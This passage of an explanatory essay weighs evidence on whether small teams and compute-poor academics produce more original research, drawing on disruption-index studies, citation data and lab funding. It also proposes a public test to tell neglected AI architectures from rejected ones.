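Wu and colleagues found that solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the most-cited 5%, but 72% more likely to write one in the most disruptive 5%. Nearly two-thirds of team size's effect on disruptiveness remained when they compared papers by the same scientists in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject. However, small teams with government grants were no more disruptive than large ones, perhaps because reviewers prefer safe proposals.

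Critics object that the index depends heavily on how many references a paper has. Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper alone, 40 cite it with its references, and 400 cite only the references. The index is then (60 − 40)/500, or 0.04. If the paper had also cited one very famous work, the 400 might have been 9,900. The index would then be 20/10,000, or 0.002, though the paper's contribution would be the same.

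Reference lists have grown longer. The average in Nature rose from 7 references in 1970 to 51 in 2020, according to *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024). Teams have also grown, so a simple comparison could mistake a change in citation habits for an effect of team size. After allowing for this in 7.8 million articles, Petersen and colleagues found that team size had a tiny effect on the disruption index, which became positive from about eight authors. They add that Wu and colleagues ranked papers by score, which made small differences look large because most papers score almost the same.

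In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) ran all the statistical models they considered reasonable to test whether larger teams produce less disruptive research. Larger teams consistently did, but the difference was so small that Leibel and Bornmann doubt it matters in practice.

The argument resumed in October 2026 with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026). Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of solo authors. The relationship reversed, and larger teams came out as more disruptive. They then proposed a new index, which averages D calculated separately for each reference. The new index rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it distinguishes prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than the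 old index does.

Lingfei Wu, who led the original study, soon replied with two colleagues in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). They use the example of a Nobel-winning experiment that created an exotic state of matter in sodium. Another group had already done this with rubidium, so the sodium paper extended an earlier discovery. The old index gives the sodium paper −0.55, but the new one gives it +0.61.

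Their explanation is that the new index counts every reference equally, whether it is famous or hardly ever cited. For a single reference, the score is

(N − 2a) / (N + b)

where N is the number of papers that cite the new paper, a is the number that cite both it and the reference, and b is the number that cite only the reference. Suppose a reference has 100 citations, all from papers that also cite the new one. If the new paper has 100 citations, it scores −1. If it has 1,000, it scores +0.8. Most reference lists contain many little-cited papers, and these can push the average up even if the new paper builds closely on one important predecessor. Among papers by teams of the same size, the new index rises with the length of the reference list. Larger teams tend to cite more papers, so this may account for part of the rise that Huang and Xie found.

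Lin and colleagues also compared papers with the same number of references and found that teams were more likely than solo authors to produce strongly developmental work. This test did not measure strongly disruptive work, which teams could also be more likely to produce.

The most careful comparisons suggest that any advantage of small teams is slight, and researchers still disagree about whether small or large teams have the advantage. The finding may not apply to AI. Wu and colleagues found that computing was one of the few fields that did not follow their pattern, probably because their data covered only journals and computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. Small teams can also work inside large organisations. The Tiny Recursive Model, for example, has a single author, who worked for Samsung. These studies therefore give little reason to expect outsiders to be more original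 than a small team inside a large laboratory.

### What academics can do with their chips

Academics can typically use only about four graphics processors. Shared national computers help some of them. In the United States, a pilot programme for AI research has supported about 900 research teams and educators. But Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the leading research universities made up 71% of the users of national computers between 2014 and 2023, and used about three-quarters of the computing time.

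*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also reports a median of four chips for accepted papers, so a typical academic has enough for a typical paper. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks.) The average is 46 chips because a few papers used far more. Papers can understate how many chips were used, though. When the researchers checked 140 papers with their first authors, 46% said they had used more chips than the paper mentioned, often for experiments they left out.

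Hao and colleagues found that better-equipped institutions tend to produce more-cited work. Chen, Bao and colleagues seem to disagree in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026).

| | Hao and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 5,889 on foundation models, 2022–2024 | 13,921 on language processing, 2020–2025 |
| Measure of compute | Number of chips and their combined speed | Combined speed of the largest set of chips in the paper |
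| Main comparison | Average citations of different institutions | Individual papers on the same topic from the same year |
| Link with citations | Modest for the number of chips, stronger for speed | Ten times the speed goes with a rise of 3.5 percentile points |

The results are compatible because citation percentiles vary widely between papers, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. A difference of 3.5 points barely helps to predict how one paper will do, and adding compute to Chen and colleagues' model explained only another 0.4% of the variation. But averaging 100 independent papers reduces the standard deviation to about 3 points, which makes the same difference much easier to see. Institutions with more compute may also have better-known researchers, which would strengthen the link that Hao and colleagues found.

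The fifth of papers that used the most computing power accounted for 84 to 90% of all the computing power used, but only 27 to 32% of the citations. Of those papers, 14.5% were among the most-cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the rest. Researchers with only a few chips can evidently still write influential papers.

This evidence is less reassuring about the range of ideas. Chen and colleagues compare papers on the same topic, so their adjusted result leaves out any effect of computing power on which topics people choose. Papers on language-model agents and code used much more computing power than papers on syntax. Neither study can include experiments that nobody could afford to run. Citations also partly reflect what is already popular.

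### What large laboratories do with unusual ideas

Large laboratories also pay for research into alternatives. According to Transformer, OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures. The hire is good evidence that OpenAI thinks a replacement for the transformer is worth looking for, though not that it will devote much compute to one. Shazeer came from Google DeepMind, so his move did not add anyone to the field.

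Google's history shows how an alternative approach can become useful later. DeepMind concentrated on reinforcement learning in its early years, while researchers elsewhere in Google developed the transformer. Language models then became the dominant approach, and both groups had to catch up with OpenAI. But reinforcement learning later became an important part of training language models, so a company that had kept that expertise was well placed to use it. The episode also supports the worry about narrowing, since one competitor's success changed the direction of both groups.

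A large laboratory can cheaply keep a few alternatives in reserve. Fifty researchers on $350,000 a year, with 2,000 H100s at $2 an hour, would cost about $53 million a year, or 0.3% of the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. It is harder to get a very large run for one of their ideas. Managers can use scaling laws to predict the gains from enlarging the current model, but they have no such prediction for a new design, so the new design often won't get the compute.

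Researchers who lose that argument can now leave and look for investors, who have put over a billion dollars into each of several unorthodox companies. This makes it less likely that a few laboratories could block a good idea. But it helps famous researchers most, because an unknown person with the same idea would find it much harder to raise money.

### How to tell neglect from rejection

The AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum has compared his own work with backpropagation, which achieved little for decades until computers became fast enough. He hopes his ideas will have the same success, though perhaps not for another 20 years. Anyone whose idea has not worked yet can make this comparison, so it cannot identify the good ideas, and it is more useful to look at how an idea has done in tests over time.

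| Question | Sign of neglect | Sign of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| How much tuning did it get? | Much less than the standard method | About as much |
| At what sizes did people test it? | One small size | Several, and it did not improve faster than the standard method |
| Why did they stop? | They lacked data, chips or money | They found a fault that more compute would not fix |
| What happened in a later, fairer test? | It did well | It failed again |

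Neural networks before 2012 fit the middle column. The two-speed design of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model is closer to the last column, because an ordinary transformer did nearly as well in the same training program. Meta's work on V-JEPA 2 makes it hard to call JEPA neglected, but JEPA has had far less compute than the largest language models.

Outsiders cannot fill in the table for most ideas. If nobody has published a large test of an idea, nobody may have run one, or several laboratories may have run one and kept the failure private. Laboratories could settle many of these cases by publishing a list of the ideas they abandoned and the compute they spent on each, but this would help their competitors.

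A public funder could test whether the field neglects good ideas by drawing 100 unusual ones at random from old papers and giving each the same tuning as the standard method. Comparing two methods at four sizes, up to 10^20 FLOP, costs around $310 in chip time. Even if tuning made that 20 times more expensive, testing all 100 ideas would cost about $620,000, plus salaries. If several did well, that would be strong evidence of neglect. If all 100 failed, the true success rate would probably be below 3%. If the funder tested only 20 and all failed, the rate could still be as high as 14%.

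Such a test would miss ideas that work only in much larger models. An idea that needs a different kind of chip would run slowly on ordinary chips, so the testers would have to count its calculations as well as measure its running time.
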